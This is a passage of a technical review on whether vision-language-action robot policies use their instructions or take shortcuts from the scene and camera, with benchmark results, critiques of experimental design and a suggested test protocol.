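Xie and Alanwar found a clear case of a policy using redundant language input. They fine-tuned OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, on the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations after painting a coloured square in the corner of every image from the main camera. Each of the ten tasks had its own colour, so the image identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. They also trained a control policy on the same demonstrations without the squares.

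The first policy followed the sentence rather than the square, which suggests that redundancy alone does not lead policies to ignore language. When the square and the sentence disagreed, it carried out the sentence in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the control. When the sentence was unreadable, it performed the task that the square indicated in only 7–8% of episodes, no better than picking one of the ten tasks at random. Removing the square or changing its colour at test time made a difference of at most 5 percentage points.

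Xie and Alanwar attribute this to OpenVLA's pretraining, which had already connected sentences to actions, so the policy could fit the demonstrations without learning to use the square. They suggest that the policy relies on the layout in LIBERO-Object because the vision encoder already represents it. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The square was a small, arbitrary mark, and fine-tuning trained only a low-rank update to the weights for about 15,000 steps, so the network may have been unable to learn the square. Training a policy on the marked images without sentences would test this. Even so, the result confirms that a policy can fail to rely on the scene even when the scene identifies the task in every training frame.

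### Tying the camera to the task

Xing and colleagues built a correlation between scene and task into the data and then varied its strength. They started from the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, which differ in where the bowl starts, and removed the second bowl from the scene. They then split the demonstrations into two sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera angles and its own set of bowl starting positions. For each task, they rendered LIBERO's 50 recordings from four random angles each, which gave 200 demonstrations.

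At test time they swapped the pairings, showing the starting positions from one sub-dataset at the camera angles from the other. Suppose that during training the bowl was always in the drawer when the camera was on the left. A policy that relies on the camera angle will reach into the drawer whenever it sees the table from the left, even if the bowl is visible somewhere else and the instruction gives its location.

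The experiments changed the diversity within each sub-dataset by widening its range of camera angles or raising the number of starting positions from one to five. They changed the disparity between the sub-datasets by moving the two ranges of angles apart, or by either interleaving the two sets of positions on the table or keeping them in separate areas.

Xing and colleagues applied this procedure to three policies. Diffusion Policy is a small network that receives only images, and MiniVLA is a VLA with under a billion parameters. The researchers trained both from scratch. They fine-tuned the third, π0, from its pretrained weights to find out whether a policy already trained on a lot of robot data would take the same shortcut.

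When the training data had little diversity or large disparity, all three policies relied on the camera angle and never succeeded on the crossed pairs. They began to succeed as diversity rose or disparity fell. Xing and colleagues used different settings for each policy because they were looking for the range of angles in which its behaviour changed. The results therefore show that the structure of the data can determine whether a policy relies on the camera angle, but not how often real datasets cause this reliance or which policy is least prone to it.

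Besides measuring success rate, they had people watch a video of every trial and score the degree of shortcut learning. A trial scored 1 if the robot clearly performed the task associated with the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous (for instance, if it aimed halfway between two places), and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, whether or not it succeeded. As the data improved, the shortcut score fell while the success rate was still zero, so the success rate alone would have missed this effect of the better data.

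The scores depend on human judgement, and the published rubric has no provision for hiding from the judges which policy they were watching. This matters most in ambiguous trials. If a robot hesitates between two places, a judge could conclude either that it is following the instruction poorly or that it is relying only partly on the shortcut.

The simulated experiment also doesn't isolate the use of language. With only one bowl on the table, the image shows where the bowl is, so a policy could ignore the sentence and still succeed on every crossed pair. Diffusion Policy, which has no language input, succeeded on some of them. The experiment measures whether the camera angle overrides everything else, including the visible bowl.

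Adding starting positions reduced the shortcut in the two VLAs, MiniVLA and π0, but not in Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues suggest that Diffusion Policy struggles to work out which parts of the image matter because it gets no language instructions. That may be right, but Diffusion Policy also differs from the other two in size and architecture. Training MiniVLA without its instructions would test the explanation without those differences.

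### Why more viewpoints can make things worse

More varied training data can lower a policy's success rate. Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints in MiniVLA's training data from two to ten, giving each task its own viewpoint, and success on the same test positions and angles fell to zero.

The reason is that the extra viewpoints carried information about the task. With two viewpoints and five tasks filmed from each, knowing the viewpoint narrows the ten tasks to five, which leaves log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of uncertainty. With ten viewpoints, one per task, each viewpoint's sub-dataset contains a single task, so no uncertainty is left. The normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task rises from 0.46 to 1.

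The same ten viewpoints would have been useful if every task had been recorded from all of them, because the policy could not then have inferred the task from the viewpoint. If a laboratory moves its camera for each new task, its images look diverse, but the policy can more easily infer the task from the viewpoint instead of the goal.

### Breaking the link on a real robot

Xing and colleagues repeated the test on a real robot arm with two cameras. They recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, all from the right. Both bags were always on the table, so only the instruction and the camera view indicated which one to pick up, which makes this a better test of language than the simulated version. After fine-tuning π0 on these demonstrations, they tested each instruction with the camera that had not been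 used to record that task.

| Training data for π0 | Degree of shortcut | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object, seen from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus synthetic images from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

With the original demonstrations, π0 mostly did the task associated with the camera. Xing and colleagues then added demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both sides. They call this a "bridge" because it gives the two sub-datasets an instruction in common. The judges no longer saw any shortcut, and the success rate rose to 0.75. In the remaining quarter of the trials, the robot apparently tried to follow the instruction but failed.

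The size of this effect is surprising, because the new demonstrations left the original correlation in place. The tissue bag task still appeared only from the left and the snack bag task only from the right. A policy could have fitted all the data by following the instruction for the third object and relying on the camera for the other two. π0 instead generalised to combinations it had never seen. Its pretraining may have helped, since it already had some connection between words and objects. Having more demonstrations of any kind may also have helped. A control with the same number of extra demonstrations of the two original tasks would separate this effect from that of the bridge.

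Xing and colleagues addressed the correlation directly with synthetic images. They used ZeroNVS, a model that generates new views of a scene from a single picture, to turn every left-camera image into a right-camera image and the reverse, so each task appeared from both sides without any new recordings. The resulting policy succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, ten for each of the two crossed pairs. The policy trained with the third object succeeded in 15, but that difference could be chance. The original policy succeeded in only 4, and chance would not readily explain the improvement from 4 to 11.

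### Swapping the objects in recorded images

Their last remedy edits the objects instead of the viewpoint. It addresses a failure seen in three policies trained on OXE. When asked in SimplerEnv to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge collection, all three picked up a Coke can, a task from another collection.

Xing and colleagues created a similar problem on the real arm. They recorded 20 demonstrations with a banana, always from the left camera and on a yellow tablecloth, and 20 with a watermelon, always from the right camera and without a tablecloth. Each demonstration had only one of the two objects on the table. In the test, both were present, and the instruction named the one that had not appeared in that setting in the demonstrations. π0 scored 0.8 for shortcut learning.

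To break the association, they cut the target object out of each recorded image, filled in the background and pasted the other object in the same place. The recorded movement, which had ended at the banana, now ended at a watermelon on the yellow tablecloth. They also put the banana back somewhere else as a distractor. Training on the edited images lowered the shortcut score to 0.25. In SimplerEnv, where they fine-tuned π0 on 242 successful simulated episodes from two environments, the same editing lowered the score only from 1.0 to 0.68.

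These experiments used a simplified version of the editing procedure, so they report only the shortcut score, not success rates. The edits also added a distractor as well as making the swap, and the original training images never contained a distractor. Adding a second object might have helped even without the swap, because a policy trained only on images of single objects has not been trained to choose between them.

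### More tasks in the same scene

Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more demonstrations in ambiguous scenes, where only the instruction identifies the task. Hou and Zhao (2026) tried this with π0.5 in *LangGap*. They wrote new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes, such as putting the bowl on the stove in a scene where it had always gone on the plate, and generated demonstrations with a scripted controller.

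| Tasks in fine-tuning | New tasks tested | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | 1 | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new, 1 original | 5 | 0% | 28% |
| 5 new, 40 original | 5 | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | 16 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new, 40 original | 16 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The policy easily learned a single new task, but a policy that does only one task doesn't need language. With five new tasks, success rose from zero to 28%, then fell back to nearly zero when the training data also included the original LIBERO tasks. Hou and Zhao call this effect dilution and conclude that more data of this kind will not be enough without better architectures and training methods.

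The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Training lasted 200,000 steps whether the dataset held 300 demonstrations or about 2,000, so the policy trained on each new demonstration about a seventh as often in the larger mixture. Undertraining could explain much of the drop. The 28% is also less impressive if the six tasks shared one scene, as the benchmark's design suggests, because a skilled policy that picked among them at random would then have scored about 17%. π0.5 succeeded in only 6.2% of episodes on 16 tasks, with about 150 demonstrations of each. It may well have failed to learn the movements, and the success rate alone cannot show whether it did that or ignored the instruction.

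### Randomising where the objects stand

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, tried to make that distinction. In their simulation, the instruction tells the arm which of five objects on a table to grasp (an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug or a marker). The movement is much the same each time, and only the target changes. They generated up to 100,000 demonstrations with reinforcement learning agents that had direct access to the objects' positions.

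They trained policies on data in which the objects were placed more and more freely. At first each object had its own region of 4 × 6 cm, similar to the variation in LIBERO. The regions then grew to 8 × 12 cm and 12 × 16 cm, and finally the objects could be anywhere in an area of 35 × 50 cm. Besides success, they recorded how often the robot grasped any object and how often the gripper finished within 5 cm of the requested object. The table gives their results for SmolVLA, a compact VLA with 450 million parameters, over 100 test episodes per row.

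| Placement | Grasped the requested object | Grasped any object | Finished near the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 cm regions | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 × 12 cm regions | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| 12 × 16 cm regions | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere, five objects | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Anywhere, one object | 15% | 24% | 38% |

In the smallest regions, a policy could finish within 5 cm of the target by going to one memorised spot for each instruction. In the largest regions, that would work only about 40% of the time, so finishing that close 100% of the time means that SmolVLA was using the camera to find the object. Task success still fell to 41%, mainly because the robot reached the right object but failed to grasp it, which is a problem of motor precision and has little to do with the instruction.

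With objects anywhere on the table, SmolVLA's success rate fell to 2%. Emukpere and colleagues attribute this to a failure to select the requested object, because success rose to 15% when there was only one object on the table. But that 15% also shows that the policy was poor at reaching and grasping even when it had nothing to choose between. Adding a second object reduced the rate of grasping anything from 24% to 4%, whereas the rate would have stayed near 24% if choosing the wrong target were the main problem. Since the policy usually picked up nothing, the full randomisation test only partly separates ignored instructions from failed reaching.

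The policy still rarely succeeded when trained on more data. The paper's introduction gives a 2% success rate after 100,000 demonstrations, while its detailed results list 2% after 10,000 and 1% after 100,000, a difference too small to be meaningful over 100 episodes. π0.5's success rate went from 4% to 6%. These results may understate the benefit of the extra data. Each demonstration has 50 time steps, so the largest dataset has five million time steps. The default training run of 30,000 updates with 128 examples each covers 3.84 million, which is less than one pass. With 10,000 demonstrations, the same run makes more than seven passes. For π0.5, the researchers also froze the pretrained VLM and trained only the action expert, which may have limited how well the policy could learn to locate objects.

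Their test with held-out combinations is much more informative about whether the policy uses the instruction. They used the small regions again, but placed each object in three of the five during training and kept the other two for the test. The policy saw every object and every region in training, but not every pairing. On familiar pairings, SmolVLA grasped the requested object in 44% of episodes and finished near it in 100%. On new pairings, it never succeeded and finished near the requested object in only 2% of episodes, although it grasped something in 31%.

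A policy that ignored the instruction and went to an object at random would finish near the right one about a fifth of the time in both conditions. SmolVLA did far better than that on familiar pairings, so it was using the instruction, but it did far worse than that on new pairings. The most likely explanation is that it had learned which regions go with each word and looked for the object only there.

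## Tests that change or remove the goal of a trained policy

Retraining shows what a policy can learn from a set of demonstrations, but someone who downloads a trained policy needs to know how that particular network behaves. Testing this takes less compute than retraining, because the experimenter leaves the weights alone and changes the policy's input at test time. They can blank the instruction, replace it with gibberish, reword it or request another task. Blanking is the easiest change to make, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Requesting another task gives the clearest answer.

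### Blank instructions

Masking has a precedent in research on agents that follow written directions through a building. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) argued that researchers should compare such agents with versions that lack the pictures or the directions. They trained those versions without the missing input, as Lian and colleagues did with their unconditioned policy. Masking, by contrast, needs no training, so it works on any released model.

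On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, Fang and colleagues masked the instruction given to the VLAs π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with a newer fine-tuning recipe.

| Success without an instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 83.2% | 28.0% | 68.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.2% | 26.8% | 56.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | 85.0% | 15.6% | 71.6% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 10.0% | 3.4% | 10.2% |
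| Average | 69.1% | 18.5% | 51.7% |
| Average with the instruction | 97.1% | 94.2% | 96.9% |

The LIBERO-Goal row mainly confirms that the mask worked, since only the instruction identifies the task there. In the other suites, a high score means that the scene is enough for the policy to select the task. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, completes 98.2% of LIBERO-Object episodes without an instruction. Such a score doesn't show what the policy would do if the instruction disagreed with the scene, because it may respond to both cues and be able to select the task from either one alone.

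A low score is harder to interpret. π0 loses about 76 points on average without its instruction. It may depend on the instruction, or the blank may disrupt it because every training example came with a sentence. Another of Fang and colleagues' results suggests that the blank does disrupt it. When they gave π0 instructions for different tasks in LIBERO-Long scenes, it still completed the scene's original task in 63.1% of trials, compared with 15.6% when it had no instruction. The figures were 45.0% and 26.8% in LIBERO-Object scenes, but 19.1% and 28.0% in LIBERO-Spatial scenes. An instruction for a different task should be no more helpful than a blank for completing the original one, although some of the LIBERO-Long instructions may share a step with it. The masked average of 18.5% therefore probably understates how well π0 can choose a task from the scene.

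Recording where the arm moves also helps show what a policy does without an instruction. Over 50 such trials, π0.5's grasps still centred on the object from the scene's training task, so the policy fell back on that task rather than moving at random.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the same test in *LIBERO-Plus*. They report that OpenVLA-OFT's performance dropped a lot only on LIBERO-Long, which they attribute to long tasks needing more guidance. Fang and colleagues found instead that it kept 85% on LIBERO-Long and collapsed on LIBERO-Goal. Fang and colleagues' result is more plausible, because no policy can average much more than 10% on LIBERO-Goal without an instruction. If OpenVLA-OFT did do well on LIBERO-Goal with a blank instruction, it must still have received some information about the original instruction.

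### Nonsense and paraphrases

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced a request to put the salad dressing in the basket with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx". The arm followed nearly the same path and picked up the salad dressing. When they removed the bottle, the arm still reached to where the bottle usually stood and closed the gripper on nothing. They present these as illustrations from one LIBERO-Object task and give no success rates.

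If a policy still performs its usual task when given a gibberish instruction, it doesn't need the instruction in that scene. If it fails, the result is as ambiguous as a failure with a blank instruction, because the string is unlike anything in training and could itself cause the failure.

A paraphrase is closer to the training sentences and leaves the task unchanged. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) lists several paraphrases for a LIBERO-Spatial task in which the robot must move a particular black bowl onto a plate. One mainly replaces the verbs, using "retrieve" for "pick up" and "settle" for "place". Another rearranges the whole sentence to begin "between the plate and the ramekin there is a black bowl".

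A policy may keep succeeding when its instruction is reworded either because it understands the new wording or because it ignores the instruction. A drop in success shows that the words affect the policy, though not in the way the user wants.

Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions of ten VLAs as part of LIBERO-Plus, which makes seven kinds of change to the LIBERO tasks. Success fell by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. Their conclusion that the models tend to ignore language completely is too strong for most of them, since π0 lost 33 points and OpenVLA lost 50. It better fits OpenVLA-OFT, which lost 15.6. Fei and colleagues thought OpenVLA-OFT was unlikely to be matching keywords, because some of the rewrites replaced the keywords and success hardly fell.

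LIBERO-Para, a benchmark by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), is a harsher test. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that it contains 4,092 paraphrases for LIBERO-Goal, 2,963 of which change the wording of both the action and the object. *CoBoVLA* (2026) compiles reported results for four earlier models that succeed about 98% of the time with the original wording. On LIBERO-Para, their success rates fall by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points. VLA-Adapter's falls the most, from 98.2% to 46.3%.

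### Why a synonym can matter more than gibberish

Zhou and colleagues report that policies repeat their task after meaningless text, but also that small changes of wording severely affect them. Differences between the scenes could explain this. The salad dressing task comes from LIBERO-Object, where the layout identifies the task. The large drops on LIBERO-Para occur in LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies it. Perhaps policies learn to use the sentence as a lookup key only where the scene leaves the task open. Gibberish would then be harmless in a LIBERO-Object scene, while in LIBERO-Goal a synonym that retrieved the wrong task would make the episode fail.

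OpenVLA-OFT fits this account well. Without an instruction, it loses almost nothing on LIBERO-Object and nearly everything on LIBERO-Goal.

The LIBERO-Plus results allow a rough check on the other models. If a policy needed words only in LIBERO-Goal, rewording that cut its success there from 97% to 10% would lower its average over the four suites by only about 22 points. OpenVLA-OFT lost less than that (15.6 points), but π0 and OpenVLA lost far more (33 and 50). If LIBERO-Plus spreads its reworded tasks evenly over the suites, the wording must also affect these two policies in scenes that identify the task. π0's collapse after masking also suggests this. The account therefore describes OpenVLA-OFT but not VLAs in general.

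Paraphrases can also have little effect even when the scene is ambiguous. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal with the paraphrases from LIBERO-PRO, and its success fell only from 96.4% to 94.6%. GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, fell from 94.2% to 93.8%. A lookup can still work after rewording as long as the new sentence is closer to the right training instruction than to any other. LIBERO-Para's paraphrases probably differ more from the originals, but the same policy would have to be tested on both sets to separate the difficulty of the paraphrases from differences between models.

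*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that models' success rates range from 51% to 82% on LIBERO-Para, which rewords the instructions. The model with the best average on LIBERO-Plus, a broader robustness test, ranked fourth on LIBERO-Para, so a good overall robustness score does not imply tolerance of new wording.

### Counterfactual instructions in a familiar scene

A counterfactual instruction sends a policy that follows the request and one that follows the scene to different objects. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF for this kind of test. Its 50 tasks use the layouts of LIBERO and form four suites:

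- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) requests objects that were previously part of the background.
- CF-Object (10 tasks) requests a different object from the usual one.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) has several steps and new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) requests objects that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

Each policy gets a faithful score for the requested task and a biased score for the task paired with that scene in training. Each score is measured both as a grounding rate, which counts touching the right object, and as a success rate. The table gives averages over the four suites, with 50 trials per task.

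| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Touched old object | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

The biased score helps distinguish policies that carry out the wrong task from those that lack the skill for the new one. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of trials and the old task in 78.6%, so it was mostly carrying out the wrong task competently. π0.5 does somewhat better, but it is still more than four times as likely to complete the old task as the requested one. It completed neither in at least a quarter of its trials, and those failures could have several causes, especially in CF-OOD, where the policy may not know how to grasp the new object.

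Zhang and colleagues reran π0.5 on three of the suites and reproduced its low success rates, with 24.7% on CF-Spatial (originally 24.4%), 5.6% on CF-Object (originally 5.8%) and 6.5% on CF-OOD (originally 6.9%).

Fang and colleagues also removed the old target object from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same requests. Averaged over the three policies, the grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and the success rate from 20% to 40%. In many trials, then, the policy could find the requested object but went to the old target when it was present. However, removing any object leaves fewer things to confuse with the requested one and makes the scene look less like the one in training. Removing an irrelevant object as a control would show how much of the improvement depends on the old target.

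### Which requests fail

Hou and Zhao changed one part of the instruction at a time. Their benchmark, LangGap, adds 59 tasks to the 40 standard LIBERO tasks and keeps the same starting scenes. They ran each task 20 times. The π0.5 policy succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

When the goal was changed to a new object, π0.5's success rate fell to 29.3%, and when it was changed to a new destination, the policy failed in all 260 episodes. Hou and Zhao infer that π0.5 almost completely ignores descriptions of target locations. But in LIBERO-Goal, where π0.5 was trained to put the bowl on both the stove and the plate, it puts the bowl on whichever one is requested, so it can use the destination in at least one scene.

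The idea that the policy looks up the nearest training instruction explains the zero better. Most of a LIBERO-Spatial instruction describes which bowl to pick up, and it ends with "place it on the plate". If "plate" is changed to "stove", the sentence is still closer to the original than to any other training instruction. A request to open a drawer in the same scene resembles nothing in LIBERO-Spatial, but LIBERO-Goal has one task that opens the middle drawer and another that opens the top one. π0.5 opened the middle drawer in 13 of 20 episodes, the top drawer in 6 and the bottom drawer, which no LIBERO-Goal task opens, in none. This explanation is a conjecture, and 20 episodes per drawer is a small sample, but a lookup would produce this order.

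Hou and Zhao also report low scores for π0 on the new tasks (8.6%), but their version of π0 succeeded only 48.3% of the time on the original tasks, compared with 94.2% in Fang and colleagues' tests. Much of its failure on the new tasks may therefore be unrelated to the instruction.

LIBERO-PRO also includes tests with changed instructions, but Chen and colleagues describe a fault in its released code. In the paraphrase and changed-task tests, the code read the instruction from the file name, which still contained the original wording, but checked success against the new task. A policy that followed its instruction perfectly would have passed every paraphrase test and failed every changed task. The maintainers have acknowledged the fault, which may partly explain Zhou and colleagues' report that performance nearly collapses when the task changes.

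π0.5 still did poorly after the fault was corrected. To check that the new tasks were feasible, Chen and colleagues ran a scripted controller that read the target from the delivered instruction and knew where every object was. The controller succeeded in 90% of its 100 LIBERO-Object trials with a changed request, while π0.5 succeeded in 11% of its trials.

The three benchmarks give very different success rates for π0.5 in scenes from the same suite:

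| Changed request | Spatial scenes | Object scenes | Goal scenes | Long scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-CF | 24.4% | 5.8% | not tested | 15.8% |
| LIBERO-PRO, corrected | 53.0% | 11.0% | 21.2% | 17.0% |
| LangGap | 5.9% | 37.7% | 30.0% | not tested |

In LIBERO-Spatial scenes, the highest success rate under counterfactual instructions is nine times the lowest. Most of that spread probably comes from the researchers' choice of new tasks, since some resemble a training task much more than others. Readers can therefore learn little about a policy from a single success rate without a description of the tasks.

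### A goal that has a detectable but tiny effect

A policy's response to its instruction can be statistically significant but too small to be useful in practice. For example, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to pick up an iPad and enter a password in *DexJoCo*, a simulated benchmark for robot hands. The instruction specified the password, a single digit from 1 to 5. They then tested the policy on three of those digits, two sums and two passwords given in words.

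| Password in the instruction | Correct digit | Entered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 30.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 11.3% |
| 1+1 | 2 | 36.0% |
| 2+2 | 4 | 6.0% |
| two | 2 | 36.7% |
| one plus one | 2 | 38.0% |

The policy entered 2 in roughly 35% of trials whatever the instruction was. When asked for 4, it entered 2 in 35.3% of trials and 4 in only 11.3%. Read alone, the rows for "1+1" and "two" could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the policy had learned some arithmetic and vocabulary.

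Wang and colleagues used a chi-square test to check whether the entered digit was independent of the instruction. They obtained p = 0.006, so the instruction almost certainly had some effect. But the normalised mutual information between instruction and digit was only 0.015, on a scale from 0 to 1.

These results are compatible because they answer different questions. For N trials and an estimated mutual information of I bits, the chi-square statistic is approximately

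χ² ≈ 2 ln(2) × N × I ≈ 1.39 × N × I.

Doubling the number of trials doubles χ² even if the dependence is no stronger, so with enough trials a very weak effect becomes significant. Unlike the p-value, which measures the evidence that an effect exists, I measures the effect's size.

If each instruction had the benchmark's usual 150 episodes, N was 1,050. A normalised value of 0.015 then corresponds to about 0.04 bits, whereas a policy that always entered the correct digit would have scored 1.38 bits on these seven instructions. The 0.04 is probably an overestimate, because random variation makes the entries for different instructions look slightly different. With seven instructions and six possible outcomes (five digits or no entry), the estimate would average about 6 × 5 / (2 ln(2) × 1,050), or 0.02 bits, even if the entries did not depend on the instruction.

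The goal was informative here, unlike in LIBERO-Object. DexJoCo draws the iPad's position from a single range for the whole task, which implies that the scene did not reveal the password. If the five digits were equally common, the instruction gave log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information, but π0.5 made almost no use of it.

The reason may be that the digit affects only the last part of the movement and the buttons are close together, so learning the difference would reduce the training loss only slightly. Poor aim seems a less likely explanation, although Wang and colleagues saw policies pick up the tablet and then miss the intended button. If the policy had aimed at the requested button and missed, its presses would have scattered around a different button for each request, and the share of 2s would have varied much more between instructions.

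### Following the instruction to the wrong place

Some policies respond strongly to the request but not to where the object is. Zhang and colleagues studied this in six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks, recording where the gripper first closed. They first swapped the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. Five of the policies went almost exclusively to the requested object's original position, and π0.5 usually did.

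This swap alone cannot show whether the scene or the instruction sent the arm to the old place, because the arm had always gone there both in that scene and after that instruction. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the scene the same and requested a different object. OpenVLA-OFT and two small VLAs, SmolVLA and TurboVLA, went to the scene's usual place, which Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scenes, which they call an instruction shortcut.

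This seems to conflict with the LIBERO-CF result that π0.5 mostly performs the scene's old task. Part of the difference may come from how the tests classify behaviour. If the ketchup used to stand where the soup now stands, a policy that is asked for ketchup and goes to the ketchup's old place will pick up the soup, which LIBERO-CF counts as the old task. A test can distinguish going to the object's old place from repeating the scene's old task only if the two lead to different places.

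Chen and colleagues classified what π0.5 did in 381 test episodes with altered requests or scenes. A person watched each episode and compared the policy's behaviour with the scene's old task, the new requirement and the other demonstrated tasks.

| Behaviour of π0.5 | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Performed the scene's old task | 200 |
| Performed another demonstrated task | 59 |
| Combined parts of several tasks | 5 |
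| Followed the new requirement, at least approximately | 101 |
| No coherent behaviour | 16 |

A second person independently labelled 117 of the episodes and agreed with the first in 91% of cases on whether the robot had followed a familiar task. The overall percentages depend on the mixture of tests Chen and colleagues chose, so they don't estimate how often a user would see each behaviour. The differences between suites are more informative. π0.5 switched to another demonstrated task in 44 of 120 episodes in LIBERO-Goal scenes, but in 2 of 72 in LIBERO-Long scenes, where it usually kept to the old task.

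The scene had not changed, so the switches are hard to explain if the policy ignores language. They also allow a test of the nearest-sentence idea. For 45 of these episodes, Chen and colleagues ranked the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions by a simple measure of word overlap with the altered instruction. The instruction for the task the robot performed ranked first in 22 episodes, whereas a random ranking would put it first in four or five. Word overlap therefore predicts much of the behaviour, but the policy must also represent the instruction in other ways.

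Vision still guides the arm over short distances. When Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it in 25 of 30 episodes. In nine other episodes, they put a different object in the target's usual place and then shifted that object by 10 cm. The arm followed the wrong object to its new position every time.

Zhang and colleagues found the same limit when they moved objects in LIBERO-Goal and left the old places empty. π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those moved 20–30 cm and 24% of those moved further. For π0 the rates were 42.5%, 0% and 0%. A lookup policy may therefore appear to locate an object from its name if the test moves the object only a few centimetres.

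### A minimal test protocol

A small protocol can be useful if it includes a changed request and a changed scene. In this example, the scene has a mug on the left, a bowl on the right and a jug at the back, and the training task in this scene was always to pick up the mug. In the demonstrations of picking up the bowl, the bowl stood at the back, where the jug is now. The table lists which object each kind of policy would pick up.

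| Test | Grounded policy | Scene shortcut | Instruction shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request for the mug | Mug | Mug | Mug |
| Paraphrase of that request | Mug | Mug | Mug, if the wording stays close |
| Request for the bowl | Bowl | Mug | Jug |
| Mug and bowl swapped, request for the mug | Mug | Bowl | Bowl |

Only the request for the bowl distinguishes all three. The swap is still worth including because a policy could pass the other tests if the requested objects happened to be in their training positions. The two objects should be at least 30 cm apart so that a policy reaching for the wrong place cannot get to the right object through short-range visual correction.

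*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding* pairs each starting state with the original instruction, a paraphrase and an instruction for another task. Using the same starting states in every condition prevents small differences in layout from affecting the comparison. However, the test uses LIBERO-Goal, where a policy that had memorised ten movements would pass all three conditions, so the test needs the swap as well.

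The experimenter should save the exact text that reaches the policy, which would have exposed the fault in LIBERO-PRO. Someone should also check that each paraphrase preserves the task. A scripted controller can confirm that the new tasks are feasible. To test whether the policy has the necessary skill, the experimenter can request the same object in a scene where the policy trained on it.

The record of each trial should include the first object the gripper touched and any task the robot completed, because the success rate alone doesn't show why a trial failed.

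Twenty trials per condition are enough to detect a policy that nearly always does the old task, but not to measure a moderate rate. An observed rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. With 100 trials, the margin at 50% shrinks to about 10 points. Those trials should cover many scenes and requests, because the result in the benchmarks above depends heavily on which request the experimenter chooses.

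## Policies fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks

Users of a released VLA usually fine-tune it on their own robot, often with a few dozen demonstrations of one or two tasks. As the constant-goal example showed, the loss does not determine how the fine-tuned policy responds to other goals. To test whether a real policy still responds to them, an experimenter has to make the same requests before and after fine-tuning and record both which object the robot goes for and whether it succeeds.

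### Thirty demonstrations with two cubes

Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, come closest to this comparison. They first ran the released π0.5 on ALOHA, a two-armed robot, without further training. The policy followed its goal in most trials, reaching for the requested object, but it never grasped the object. They attribute this failure to small hardware differences, such as the grippers and the camera position.

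They then fine-tuned it on 30 demonstrations of picking up a cube. One policy learned only from "pick up the green cube", with a red cube also on the table. Two others learned from 15 demonstrations with each colour. For one of these, both cubes were always on the table. For the other, only the requested cube was on the table, in the same position as when both were present. The 90% in the table comes from 10 trials, and the other figures come from 20.

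| Fine-tuning data | Trained cubes: went for the right one | New objects or scenes: went for the right object | New objects or scenes: picked it up | Pick-and-place: went for the right object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| Green cube only | 90% | 40% | 25% | 45% |
| Red and green, one cube in view | 65% | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| Red and green, both in view | 100% | 50% | 50% | 75% |

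After training on the green cube alone, the policy became better at grasping but worse at choosing which object to grasp. This change isn't visible in the success rate alone, because success on new objects rose from 0% to 25%. The policy chose the right object in 28 of 40 trials before this training and 17 of 40 after, a drop that would rarely occur by chance. The drop within each set of 20 trials is small enough to be chance. In one trial that Garg and colleagues illustrate, a policy fine-tuned on cube demonstrations picked up a green cube when asked for a purple one. The original policy had reached for the purple cube. This single example doesn't show how often the mistake occurred.

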